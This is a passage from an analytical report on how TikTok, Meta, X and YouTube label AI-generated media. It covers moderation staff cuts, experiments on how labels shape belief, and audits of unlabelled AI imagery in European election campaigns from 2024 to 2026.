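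By March 2026 the cuts were complete. Alistair Law, a TikTok policy director, told the committee that the company had tested the changes for speed and effectiveness and had shared some of the results with Ofcom, the British regulator. He said some of the lost jobs had involved "labelling content for AI", by which he seems to have meant preparing material to train software, not putting AI labels on posts. TikTok had also added people in at least one area where context matters, by setting up a permanent crisis team to coordinate staff during events such as riots.

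TikTok's coverage of smaller languages may not have followed the overall trend. In the first half of 2024, it had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian posts, according to Euronews. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, compiled platforms' 2024 and 2025 reports and lists 17 moderators for Estonian and 29 for Croatian. TikTok may have hired more speakers of these languages or counted existing staff differently.

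### Meta's fact-checkers and contractors

Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Meta announced 10,000 more in March 2023. These were company-wide layoffs, so the totals don't show how many of the jobs were in moderation or labelling.

A better-documented change came on 7 January 2025, when Meta said it would replace its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes, according to the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). The fact-checkers worked for independent organisations, so their departure would not show up in Meta's moderator counts. According to PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership*, they had chosen which claims to check from material flagged by Meta's systems, and Meta notified users who had shared posts the fact-checkers found misleading.

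Meta also stopped reducing the reach of suspected misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. As a result, a fake without a marker there no longer had its reach temporarily reduced while Meta waited for a fact-checker, and no longer received a fact-checker's notice. Meta could still apply its automatic "AI info" label, which never depended on fact-checkers. Stimson told the committee that by March 2026 Meta's American notes programme had about 180,000 contributors, who had written some 2 million notes. She did not say how many notes Meta had published or how many dealt with AI. Fact-checkers continue to work for Meta outside the United States.

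The next cuts affect contractors. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI review across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies supplying reviewers. Meta says people will design and check the systems and make the most complex decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta does not say who will handle disputes over AI labels or decide which posts get a High Risk label.

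### What would show that the cuts reduced labelling

The best test would measure label coverage with the same method before and after a cut, and compare the change with the change for posts that the cut did not affect. X's withdrawal from four languages created such an opportunity. Researchers could have estimated the effect as

effect = (*D*₂ − *D*₁) − (*K*₂ − *K*₁)

where *D* is the share of known fakes that X labelled or removed in the languages it dropped, *K* is the same share in the languages it kept, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share fell from 30% to 18% in the dropped languages and from 30% to 26% in the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of 8 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected all languages equally, such as more realistic AI generators.

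None of the audits covered so far made this comparison. It would also be hard to make from the EU's records, because the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate (*Trading nuance for scale?*).

A difference between languages at a single moment is weak evidence that moderator staffing affects labelling. Label coverage differed greatly between TikTok's Polish and Spanish search results in June 2025, but creators had applied nearly all the labels, so the gap may not have resulted from having too few Polish moderators.

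The available comparisons over time do not support the claim that cutting reviewers reduces automatic labelling. Coverage in upload tests rose while the companies were cutting staff. TikTok also began applying a much larger share of its AI labels itself, although it had far fewer EU moderators in 2026 than in 2024. The cuts may not have improved labelling, however, because better software could have led to both the increase in labels and the job losses.

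X's loss of engineers is a more plausible cause of poor automatic labelling. X labelled the smallest share of files among the four platforms in the Maastricht upload test, more than three years after it began cutting its safety engineers. But X also left the coalition behind Content Credentials after Musk bought the company, and its management might have chosen not to build a labelling system even with a full team.

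Response times offer some evidence that X's cuts did harm, though they don't cover AI labels. X told the eSafety Commissioner that after the purchase it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for hateful direct messages. Other things changed at the company in those months, so staff losses may not explain the whole delay. To assess labelling, researchers would need to know how long a label takes to appear after a user reports a fake, which none of the companies' figures discussed here include.

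### Other explanations for weak enforcement

A company can weaken enforcement by changing its policies even if it keeps all its staff. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 and attributed the fall to changes in Meta's policies and approach to content. Meta's choice to use High Risk labels sparingly would also limit the number of labels, however many reviewers it employed.

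The timing of some failures also suggests that the latest cuts weren't to blame. Meta left the Philippine protest video and the Haifa video without High Risk labels in 2025, before it announced its plan to replace contractors. Earlier layoffs could have contributed, but the Oversight Board's account points to how Meta referred posts to its policy team. At X, the head of product noticed the fake video of the Burj Khalifa, so a shortage of moderators can't explain why it stayed up without a label.

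The volume of AI-generated media has also grown. If the number of convincing fakes doubles and a team can review only as many as before, the share it reviews halves. Staff cuts make this worse, but even a team of constant size would fall behind unless software did more of the reviewing.

### What the companies' automation figures measure

The companies' case for automation starts with scale. Law said users upload 100 million videos to TikTok every day. If one person could check 1,000 videos a day, TikTok would need 100,000 reviewers working every day to check each video once. Human reviewers can check only some videos, so it matters how well the software chooses them.

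*Trading nuance for scale?* found that automated review was associated with quicker and more uniform enforcement across countries, while manual review was often slower and produced more country-specific decisions. Speed is valuable when a fake gets most of its views on the first day, but uniform treatment is less useful for satire or a local political rumour.

TikTok's removals have become more automated. In the first half of 2026, the company removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Law reported that in the third quarter of 2025, TikTok found 99.3% of the content it removed before any user reported it, and took down 90% before anyone viewed it.

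These percentages describe only the violations that TikTok removed. If it removed 1,000 videos, found 993 of them itself and missed another 1,000, its proactive rate would still be 99.3%. Law also said only about 2.3% of violating content fell under the integrity and authenticity rules, which include misinformation. TikTok could therefore miss many deepfakes with almost no effect on its overall rate. The figures also leave out videos that need an AI label but break no removal rule.

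Meta's test results have the same limitation. The company says its new systems stop 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and find twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers do, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also says user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. The last result is the most relevant to deepfakes, because ordinary reviewers could not act on the fake Ronaldo advert. But impersonation often involves a false account name or profile picture, so the figure doesn't show how well the systems recognise a cloned voice or an AI-generated face.

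Meta also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier methods covered around 80 languages. If they work well, they could cover languages for which Meta would struggle to hire reviewers. The announcement gives no error rates by language, and none of its results concern AI labels. In 2024, an X representative similarly told Euronews that automated tools were more effective than human staff, but gave no figures.

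## Where labels appear and what viewers conclude from them

TikTok and X put all their AI labels directly on the post, while Instagram and YouTube put some in the post's description, where viewers see them only if they open it. Experiments suggest that people who see a label usually believe the post a little less, even when it is true, and that they may trust unlabelled posts a little more.

### Labels on the post and labels behind a click

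Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the platforms' label designs in August 2026. They also calculated the share of labels in their full collection that viewers could see without opening anything.

| Platform | Wording on the post | Wording found only in the description | What viewers learn by tapping the label | Share of labels directly visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info"; "AI creator" for accounts that choose it | "Likely made with AI" | What the label means and where it came from | 60% |
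| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated"; "Contains AI-generated media" | None | What the label means, on mobile only | 100% |
| X | "Made with AI"; "Made with Grok Imagine" | None | Nothing, because they can't tap it | 100% |
| YouTube | "AI", beside an information symbol | "Made with AI" | That AI made the video and sometimes which company's signal revealed it | 82% |

Viewers need one or two clicks to see some labels. On Instagram, 34% of the collected posts had a label, but only about 20% had one visible while scrolling.

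The platforms themselves applied all the hidden notices on Instagram and YouTube. Creators applied 42% of Instagram's labels and Meta applied the other 58%. If the 40% of labels that were hidden were all Meta's, viewers had to click to find roughly two-thirds of the labels Meta applied. This gives creators another reason not to declare AI use, since declaring it brings a conspicuous label, while saying nothing may bring only a hidden notice even when Meta detects the AI.

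In 2024, Meta moved notices about AI edits into a menu, which may explain many of the hidden labels. Viewers can't tell from the label "Likely made with AI" whether AI retouched the video or created it.

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found no AI labels on Instagram's website, and Instagram's app often showed them only after a second click. TikTok's own labels were visible on both its website and its app. By August 2026, Instagram's website also showed labels.

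YouTube announced a redesign in May 2026 that made its labels more prominent. In the videos that Kuipers collected up to early 2025, most YouTube labels were in the expanded description. The share of labels that were directly visible later rose to 82%. That figure comes from a different sample, but the rise is large enough to suggest that the redesign worked. The new wording is also clearer than the earlier "Altered or synthetic content".

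The DSA lists "prominent markings" for deepfakes among the measures large platforms can take. A notice that viewers see only if they open the description is hardly prominent. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms show every label on the image or video itself and suggest that EU guidance promote a standard set of icons.

### Whether people notice and understand labels

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Europe and the United States in five groups between December 2024 and February 2025. Most participants said AI labels had played no significant role in their time online, and some had never heard of them. One had tried Instagram's creator label but could see no real difference. The sample is too small to estimate how many users notice labels, and the platforms have since made them more visible.

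The researchers then surveyed 1,354 people, some of whom saw mock social media posts with AI labels. In one group every label was correct, yet 67% of its members thought some AI images had no label, and 49% thought some real photos were falsely labelled. The wording of the questions may have encouraged these answers, but people evidently found it hard to judge whether the labels were accurate. About 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

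More detailed labels may help people understand where an image came from. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI-generated images with labels at three levels of detail. They rated the more detailed labels as more transparent, but were no more or less willing to engage with the images.

### Belief in true and false claims

An AI label describes how an image was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether people distinguish between the two. Each participant judged 24 posts, six for each combination of claim (true or false) and image (AI-generated or real). A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI image, and a third group saw labelling that was wrong on one in three posts.

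The table compares the control group with the other two groups combined. The percentage-point changes are approximate values for a typical participant and post, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

| Post | Change in correct answers when labels were present |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | About 3 points more |
| True claim with an AI image | About 5 points fewer |
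| False claim with a real photo | About 3 points fewer |
| True claim with a real photo | No significant change |

Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as more likely to be false and unlabelled ones as more likely to be true. This helped them judge AI fakes but led to more mistakes on two of the other three kinds of post.

The researchers also measured how well people told true claims from false ones overall, using a standard score from psychology:

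*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal distribution. A score of 0 means the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it means people did slightly worse with labels, which are meant to protect them from misinformation.

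The harm to true claims may matter less in practice for now. The researchers found too few real examples of AI images with true captions, so they had to write the captions themselves, and most news agencies don't illustrate stories with realistic AI images.

Other experiments found a similar loss of belief in true posts. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which a total of 11,044 participants evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, but also made people less willing to believe or share posts whose claims were true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labels lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, whether a person or AI had written them. Participants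 took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false.

The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which AI labels on science posts made correct information less credible but, contrary to other results, made misinformation more credible. The effect of a label may therefore depend on the subject, and perhaps on whether people see AI as a source of expertise.

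The evidence on wording is also mixed. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, compared "AI-generated" with "Misleading" in a German experiment and found almost identical effects. They cite an American experiment in which "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice the 0.14 for "AI-generated". A blunter label might therefore have a stronger effect, but it would also do more damage to an authentic photo.

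### Deepfakes that still influence people after a warning

People can accept that a video is fake and still let it affect their opinion of the person in it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied this in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, using videos of people apparently confessing to a crime or moral wrongdoing. They ran three preregistered experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, according to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. A sizeable share of participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, even after an explicit warning that it was a deepfake.

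The supplement to *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of Clark and Lewandowsky's paper, describes the video from the first two experiments. The one-minute video seems to be a clip from a longer recording. In it, a fictional local politician called John Carter sits in a bar with a glass of wine, talking quietly to someone off camera.

Participants had never heard of Carter, so the video was nearly all they had to judge him by. Viewers know much more about a famous politician, so a fake may change their opinion less. But the warnings in the experiments were more explicit than a small "AI info" label, which many people scrolling past will miss. A platform label is therefore unlikely to counter the effect of a fake confession better than these warnings did.

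PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a related experiment in two countries. Most participants found the altered videos far less believable than genuine articles, yet the videos still harmed the politicians' reputations. A label that only increases disbelief may therefore offer limited protection.

Labels may do even less when AI-generated text makes an argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested policy messages on four subjects, including drug imports and the pay of college athletes, and found them just as persuasive with an AI label. This makes sense, since an argument can be good no matter who wrote it. A fabricated video is different because its force depends on viewers believing it records a real event.

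### What people infer from a missing label

Researchers first studied this problem with fact-checks. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), whose work Pawelczyk and colleagues build on, found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without warnings. They called this the *implied truth effect*. The equivalent for AI labels would be people assuming an unlabelled image is authentic because they expect the platform to label AI-generated images.

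In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested how labels affect whether viewers believe a post, using 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 mock Instagram posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with authentic news photos. In the two groups with labels, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled. Participants rated whether the event in each post had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

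A label reduced the rating of an AI image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. After people had seen at least one label, their ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), or 0.057 standard deviations, which is about a fifth the size of the direct effect.

The increase was 0.024 for authentic photos, which is good if people were too suspicious of them before. For unlabelled AI images, it was 0.011 and not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two increases differ, so it is weaker evidence of harm than its overall result suggests.

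The other image experiments add some support. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were more likely to believe false claims with real photos when other posts had AI labels. They were also more likely to believe false claims with AI images when some of those images were unlabelled than when all were labelled. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover with headlines, so the effect may be specific to images.

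### When partial labelling could be worse than none

On a platform without AI labels, viewers judge a realistic video by its content, its source and what they already know. Once the platform starts labelling AI media, they can also consider whether the video has a label. If they expect the platform to catch most fakes, they will treat a missing label as a sign that the video is authentic, although it is only weak evidence when the platform labels a small share of AI media. A fake that the platform misses can then seem more credible than it would have before labelling began.

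Whether labelling helps overall depends on coverage. If *c* is the share of AI fakes with a visible label, *b* is the fall in belief in a labelled fake, and *s* is the rise in belief in an unlabelled one, then

average change in belief = (1 − *c*)*s* − *cb*

Labelling an AI fake lowers belief in it but raises belief in fakes that are not labelled, so labels reduce average belief in fakes only when platforms label enough of them. The German estimates are a fall of 0.091 for labelled fakes and a rise of 0.019 for unlabelled ones. With these estimates, platforms would have to label more than 0.019/(0.091 + 0.019), or about 17%, of fakes. The uncertainty in the estimated rise alone puts this threshold anywhere between about 6% and 25%.

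The Maastricht audit found labels on 33% of deepfakes under general keywords. At that rate, labels would still do slightly more good than harm, lowering average belief by about 0.017. But if viewers could see only 60% of those labels, as on Instagram, only about 20% of these deepfakes would have a visible label, and the benefit would almost disappear.

Labelling looks worse once the calculation includes false posts that AI labels don't cover, such as an old photograph presented as new. If a feed has one such post for every AI fake, and belief in it also rises by 0.019, the break-even point roughly doubles to 35%, just above the Maastricht figure.

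These averages count all fakes equally, regardless of how harmful they are. Fakes probably go unlabelled more often when their makers hide their use of AI. A platform could reduce average belief in fakes by labelling thousands of harmless AI clips, while making an unlabelled, fabricated war video more convincing.

The side effect may also grow as labelling improves, because viewers will have more reason to expect fakes to be labelled. Unlabelled fakes would then be more credible, but there would be fewer of them.

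### Mock posts and real feeds

None of the image experiments described here took place in a real feed. Höltervennhoff et al. and Pawelczyk et al. both showed people static mock posts with blurred account names and no likes or comments, then asked whether each claim or event was true. Höltervennhoff et al. also told participants beforehand that they had to identify false claims. People scrolling through a feed often spend only a few seconds on a post and may never consider whether it is real. Both the benefit of labels and the side effect are probably smaller in a real feed.

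The mix of posts was also unrealistic. Half the images in both studies were AI-generated, and in the German groups that saw labels, a quarter of the posts had one. Labels are much rarer in most feeds, so people may draw fewer conclusions from a missing label. But participants saw labels for about ten minutes, while users see them for years and may come to rely on them.

Both studies recruited paid volunteers online. The German participants had an average age of 31, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older people tended to rate AI images as slightly more authentic, so they may be especially easy to deceive, but the experiment provides the least evidence about them.

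Several large experiments have found that labels reduce belief in AI images, so the evidence for this effect is fairly good. The evidence that missing labels make fakes more credible is weaker, because the effects are small and one experiment on headlines found none. Platforms could test this much better by randomly hiding AI labels from a small share of users, then asking those users and others about the same unlabelled posts.

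### Marking authentic media as well

Teaching users what labels mean may not prevent the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Labelling authentic content may work better. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "verified" label to some headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, probably because people no longer took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. YouTube shows a similar notice on videos, "Captured with a camera", when Content Credentials confirm that the footage is authentic. But it puts the notice in the description, where few casual viewers will find it. A more prominent notice could also make viewers suspicious of genuine footage from an ordinary phone, because many authentic videos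 have no credentials.

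## Label coverage in the 2024 elections and the votes since

Researchers have counted AI labels on campaign posts in several elections since 2024, and in each count most of the AI-generated posts had no label. These audits mainly cover parties, candidates and well-known political accounts, so they are better evidence about open campaign material than about anonymous deepfakes.

### France in 2024

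The best-known audit of 2024 is the French one by Romano and colleagues, who found that neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of the 51 posts with AI-generated images. The researchers followed at most one account per party on each platform: 33 on X, 32 on Facebook, 28 on YouTube, 27 on Instagram, 11 on TikTok and seven on LinkedIn.

Three investigators independently examined each suspicious image and discussed the doubtful ones. They then ran each image through two detection tools, InVID and TrueMedia.org, and through Google Lens, which finds earlier copies of a picture but can't determine whether AI made it. They left out images they suspected but could not confirm, and concentrated on still images made entirely with AI. The 51 posts therefore very likely contain AI images, but the true number of such posts was probably higher.

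Only five of the 38 parties and coalitions had posted any. Reconquête accounted for 33 posts, Les Patriotes for nine, Rassemblement National for seven, and two smaller parties for one each. Les Patriotes had reposted pictures made by other people. About half of the 51 posts were on X and the rest were on Facebook and Instagram, so the audit provides no evidence about labelling on TikTok, YouTube or LinkedIn.

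None of the 51 posts had a label, but they used only 25 different images. Counting each image once puts the true coverage below about 12%, with 95% confidence, compared with about 6% if all 51 posts were independent. Nearly all the images came from three parties, so they may not be independent either.

French voters evidently saw these images without labels, but the platforms may not have broken their own rules. X did not require uploaders to declare AI use, and Meta did not require it for images. Meta itself began labelling images with AI markers only in May, the first month of the audit, so some posts may have appeared before then.

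Other images may have lost their markers, because Reconquête and Rassemblement National turned their AI images into branded posters, and exporting a poster from a design program can remove the original metadata. Without the original files, nobody can tell how many of the roughly 25 Facebook and Instagram posts Meta should have caught. Romano and colleagues accuse the platforms of "critical negligence", a stronger charge than the missing labels alone can support.

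The posters' design also affects how much the missing labels mattered. A picture with a slogan and a party logo is less likely to pass for a news photograph than the same picture without them. Romano and colleagues found that few comments questioned the images and took this as a sign that voters were vulnerable to them. But some commenters may have recognised the posters as illustrations and seen nothing to question.

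### European parties that had promised to label

On 9 April 2024, ten Europe-wide parties signed a voluntary code of conduct for the European Parliament elections, agreeing to use AI-generated content only if it was clearly labelled. One signatory was Identity and Democracy, a far-right coalition that included Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega.

DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* describes dozens of AI images in the coalition's campaign material, only one of which was labelled. The coalition had used the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion since autumn 2023, so the earliest images can't have broken a code it signed months later. But Lega's leader, Matteo Salvini, was still posting unlabelled AI images on X in the last weeks before the vote. One of these posts, with an AI-generated picture of a pregnant man, had 612,000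 views.

A creator's label can achieve little when others reuse the material. On TikTok, for example, a fan account published two versions of an AI-generated song praising Jordan Bardella, Rassemblement National's lead candidate. It labelled the longer version as AI but not the shorter one, which then appeared in more than 120 other videos.

The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) similarly concludes that far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy used AI images more consistently than most and repeatedly failed to label them. The parties had publicly agreed to a labelling rule and posted from official accounts. If even they don't declare their AI images, platforms can hardly rely on anonymous accounts to do so.

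### Deepfakes submitted as ads

Platforms have a better opportunity to stop undeclared fakes in ads, because they review ads before showing them. Before the 2024 votes, Google and Meta both announced that political advertisers would have to disclose realistic AI-generated or altered media.

The Dutch broadcaster BNR tested ad review at Meta, X and TikTok in May 2024, a month before the European Parliament elections. According to NL Times, BNR made deepfake videos of three party leaders, Geert Wilders, Caroline van der Plas and Rob Jetten, and submitted them as ads. Meta and X accepted the ads, but TikTok refused them, citing "suspicious behavior".

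TikTok's refusal doesn't necessarily show that it recognised the videos as fakes, because it has banned political advertising since 2019 and could have rejected them on that ground. Meta's and X's acceptance is stronger evidence about enforcement, because well-known politicians in paid ads shortly before an election are among the easiest cases for a reviewer to pick out. However, three videos are too few to establish a failure rate.

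### What companies reported under the Elections Accord

The AI Elections Accord committed its 27 signatories to tell the public what they were doing, but it did not require any particular result. A year later, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which reviewed how the signatories had informed the public.

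The accord's signatories had three opportunities to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, they could publish progress updates on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center sent them questions in December. Of the 27 companies, 85% gave Warner some information, fewer than half provided an update for the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. The center lists six companies that responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The list does not include Meta or X.

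The Brennan Center then compared the answers with the accord's eight commitments. It rated each company's progress on each commitment as met, partly met, or no reported progress, leaving out commitments that didn't apply to the company's products. It used each company's best rating from the three rounds. On average, the companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments in each round.

These ratings measure how well companies described their work. The Brennan Center says that it accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, and that the accord gave outsiders no way to do so. A company could earn the top rating by explaining its labelling system in detail, even if the system missed most AI-generated posts, while one that labelled well but never replied would be rated as having reported no progress.

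X gave Warner especially little detail, writing that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without naming a detection method or a result. Google gave much more, including details of its spending on media literacy and fact-checking. Eight months after the review, however, Google and TikTok, which had both answered all three requests, missed many AI files in Indicator's first upload test.

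The Brennan Center recommends that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts. These audits would not have to be expensive, since the Maastricht upload test showed clear differences between platforms with only 17 files. If the signatories had commissioned such a test in early 2024 and repeated it before the main votes, the public would have known whether detection was improving.

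### Why few fakes does not mean that labels worked

The companies could reply that the feared wave of election deepfakes never came, and most counts from 2024 support this. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, identified 27 viral cases of AI-generated content around the British, French and European elections. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, attributed about 6% of the misinformation it collected on the American election to generative AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

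The Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory is a group of Dutch and European research organisations. Its *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2026) cites a further count by the magazine WIRED, which documented 78 deepfakes worldwide in a year with over 60 elections. The Kofi Annan Foundation also saw no significant and widespread use of generative AI in the European elections it studied.

All these counts cover only fakes that somebody recognised. The Kofi Annan Foundation says nobody can state the exact level of AI use, because even platforms struggle to identify it. If Meta was already limiting fact-checks of AI-labelled posts in 2024, its figure may also leave out some labelled fakes. Even a small share of a very large amount of misinformation can be a lot of posts.

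The counts also differ in what they include. HEIO found 845 AI posts in a single Dutch campaign, over ten times WIRED's worldwide total for 2024, mainly because it counted every AI-generated picture in political posts, not just deepfakes. Its count could therefore be high even if few of the pictures were deceptive.

Still, the counts agree well enough that deceptive AI fakes were probably a minor part of election misinformation in 2024. They aren't evidence about labelling, because voters may see few unlabelled fakes simply because few fakes were made. If platforms labelled none of the ten deceptive fakes in one election, voters would meet ten unlabelled fakes, fewer than the 100 they would meet in an election where platforms labelled 900 out of 1,000.

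None of the French posts had a label, so something other than labelling must have limited their effect on voters. People may not have seen the pictures, may have recognised them as propaganda, or may have already made up their minds.

The Brennan Center notes that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation has changed the outcome of a major election. Fakes may still have done harm, because a fake can mislead thousands of voters without changing who wins, and researchers would struggle to detect a small effect on the result. To credit labels with preventing harm, researchers would have to show that platforms labelled a substantial share of the fakes and that voters who saw the labels believed the fakes less.

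### Poland and the Netherlands in 2025

AI Forensics' *Tiktok's Polish Elections Labels* (2025) covers TikTok during Poland's presidential election in May 2025. It is mostly about the election-information label that TikTok puts on posts about a vote, not about AI labels. The researchers searched election hashtags, identified seven accounts that alleged fraud and examined 23 of their videos, which had over 4.5 million views in total. Nearly 80% of the videos lacked the election-information label.

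They also reported four videos with AI imagery and no AI label, but they did not set out to count all the AI videos, so these four can't be used to calculate a coverage rate. The researchers found that the election-information labels appeared to users in Poland but not to users in the six other countries they tested. If platforms also vary AI labels by country, an audit from one place may not describe what users elsewhere see.

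The Dutch national election of 29 October 2025 produced a much larger sample. The University of Amsterdam's CampAIgn Tracker, part of HEIO's monitoring, followed 3,448 accounts of parties, candidates, commentators, influencers and meme pages on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X from 17 September until election day. These accounts published over 65,000 posts.

Software scored each image and video still from 0 to 1 for signs of AI, and research assistants checked everything that scored above 0.1. A threshold this low means that the assistants check many authentic pictures, but fewer AI images go unchecked. Like other audits, this one probably still misses the most convincing fakes.

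The assistants confirmed AI imagery in 845 posts, or 1.3% of the total. Of these, 32% carried a label or other disclosure. Most disclosures were platform labels rather than statements the accounts put in their text or pictures.

Label coverage was clearly better than in France a year earlier, and the sample is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But HEIO also monitored TikTok, where labels were more common, and included videos and many non-party accounts, so the improvement on any one platform may be smaller than the totals suggest.

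The unlabelled 68% also includes a lot of harmless material. About half of the images worked like stock photographs, showing landscapes, volunteers or people in the background. An AI-generated windmill behind a slogan does not mislead voters about a candidate, and Instagram did not require the party to declare it.

The other half was openly persuasive. The most successful example came from a Facebook page run by two members of parliament from the far-right PVV. The page published AI-generated images attacking migrants and political opponents, sometimes dozens a day, and had 74 million views between June and October. HEIO says Meta took no action in response to user reports. The page came down only after the newspaper de Volkskrant found death threats in its comments and a rival party filed a criminal complaint.

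An AI label would have done little about the page's main problem, because the hostility was real and many of the pictures were visibly cartoonish. But the page had a wide reach, which a count of labels by post doesn't measure. On Facebook, AI posts in the sample had about 23 times the median engagement of other posts, while on TikTok they did worse than other posts. If the most popular AI posts are less likely to have labels than the others, voters will see unlabelled AI images more often than the 68% implies. Auditors could check this by weighting each post by its views.

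### From 32% to 10%

Label coverage appeared to fall sharply in the next Dutch vote, the municipal elections of March 2026. The University of Amsterdam used the tracker again and found 192 posts with AI visuals in the first ten days, around 90% of which had no label or disclosure.

| Election | Accounts monitored | Posts with AI visuals | Share with a label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, European and legislative, 2024 | 38 parties and coalitions | 51 | 0% |
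| Netherlands, national, 2025 | Parties, candidates, commentators, influencers and meme pages | 845 | 32% |
| Netherlands, municipal, 2026 (first ten days) | Parties and candidates in 30 municipalities, national parties and selected influencers | 192 | About 10% |

The 95% interval around the 10% figure, about 6% to 15%, is far below 32%, but it assumes that the 192 posts were independent. They were not, because PVV candidates in Lelystad posted so many of them. If those candidates all used a tool that adds no marker, they would pull down the national average. The figure is also preliminary because the campaign was still under way.

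Platforms in general probably did not get worse at labelling that winter, since every platform in Indicator's upload tests except Instagram improved between October 2025 and March 2026. Instagram's poor result could explain part of the low Dutch figure. The change from national politicians and large meme pages to local candidates is at least as likely to explain the rest, since the two groups may use different tools and post different proportions of images and video.

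French parties used AI image generators again in the 2026 municipal elections. AI Forensics collected posts from 14 January to 14 March and found that most of the parties' AI-generated content was still unlabelled, even when it carried watermarks such as SynthID. By then parties were using AI for cartoon-style pictures as well as realistic ones, and increasingly in place of material made by people.

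"Most" is an improvement on "all", but it is imprecise, and the selection of parties had changed. The SynthID finding is more informative because it confirms that the pictures were AI-generated and that at least some files still had a marker after upload, whereas in France in 2024 nobody could rule out that the markers had been lost.

Meta, TikTok and X had little access to Google's SynthID detector during the campaign, so they could not necessarily read its watermarks. YouTube, which Google owns, did not have this limitation. Google's newer images often carried Content Credentials as well, which gave the other platforms a second way to identify many of these files.

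### Hungary and the ban on political ads

In autumn 2025, Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU because they did not want to apply new EU rules on political advertising. A political ad with an undeclared deepfake used to break a disclosure rule, but now the ad shouldn't run there even if it is labelled.

Political ads got past both bans. In the Netherlands, University of Amsterdam researchers reviewed about 7,000 ads that had run on Facebook and Instagram since 1 January 2026 and found over 500 from parties or local candidates, according to Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*. Many had stayed up for almost a week.

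In the campaign for the Hungarian parliamentary election of April 2026, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (*The Enforcement Gap*, 2026) traced four Facebook pages with unknown operators. The pages ran 662 ads with AI-generated videos, all aimed at a single constituency of about 76,000 voters. Two of the pages showed photorealistic scenes of war. The other two attacked the candidate of TISZA, the main opposition party, while posing as supporters of small opposition parties, which denied any connection with the pages.

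Meta removed many of the ads, often within days, but the operators published them again. One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), ran 121 ads for five videos. When an ad ended, a new one for the same video appeared by the next day 96% of the time. The page had at least one ad running every day for 50 days.

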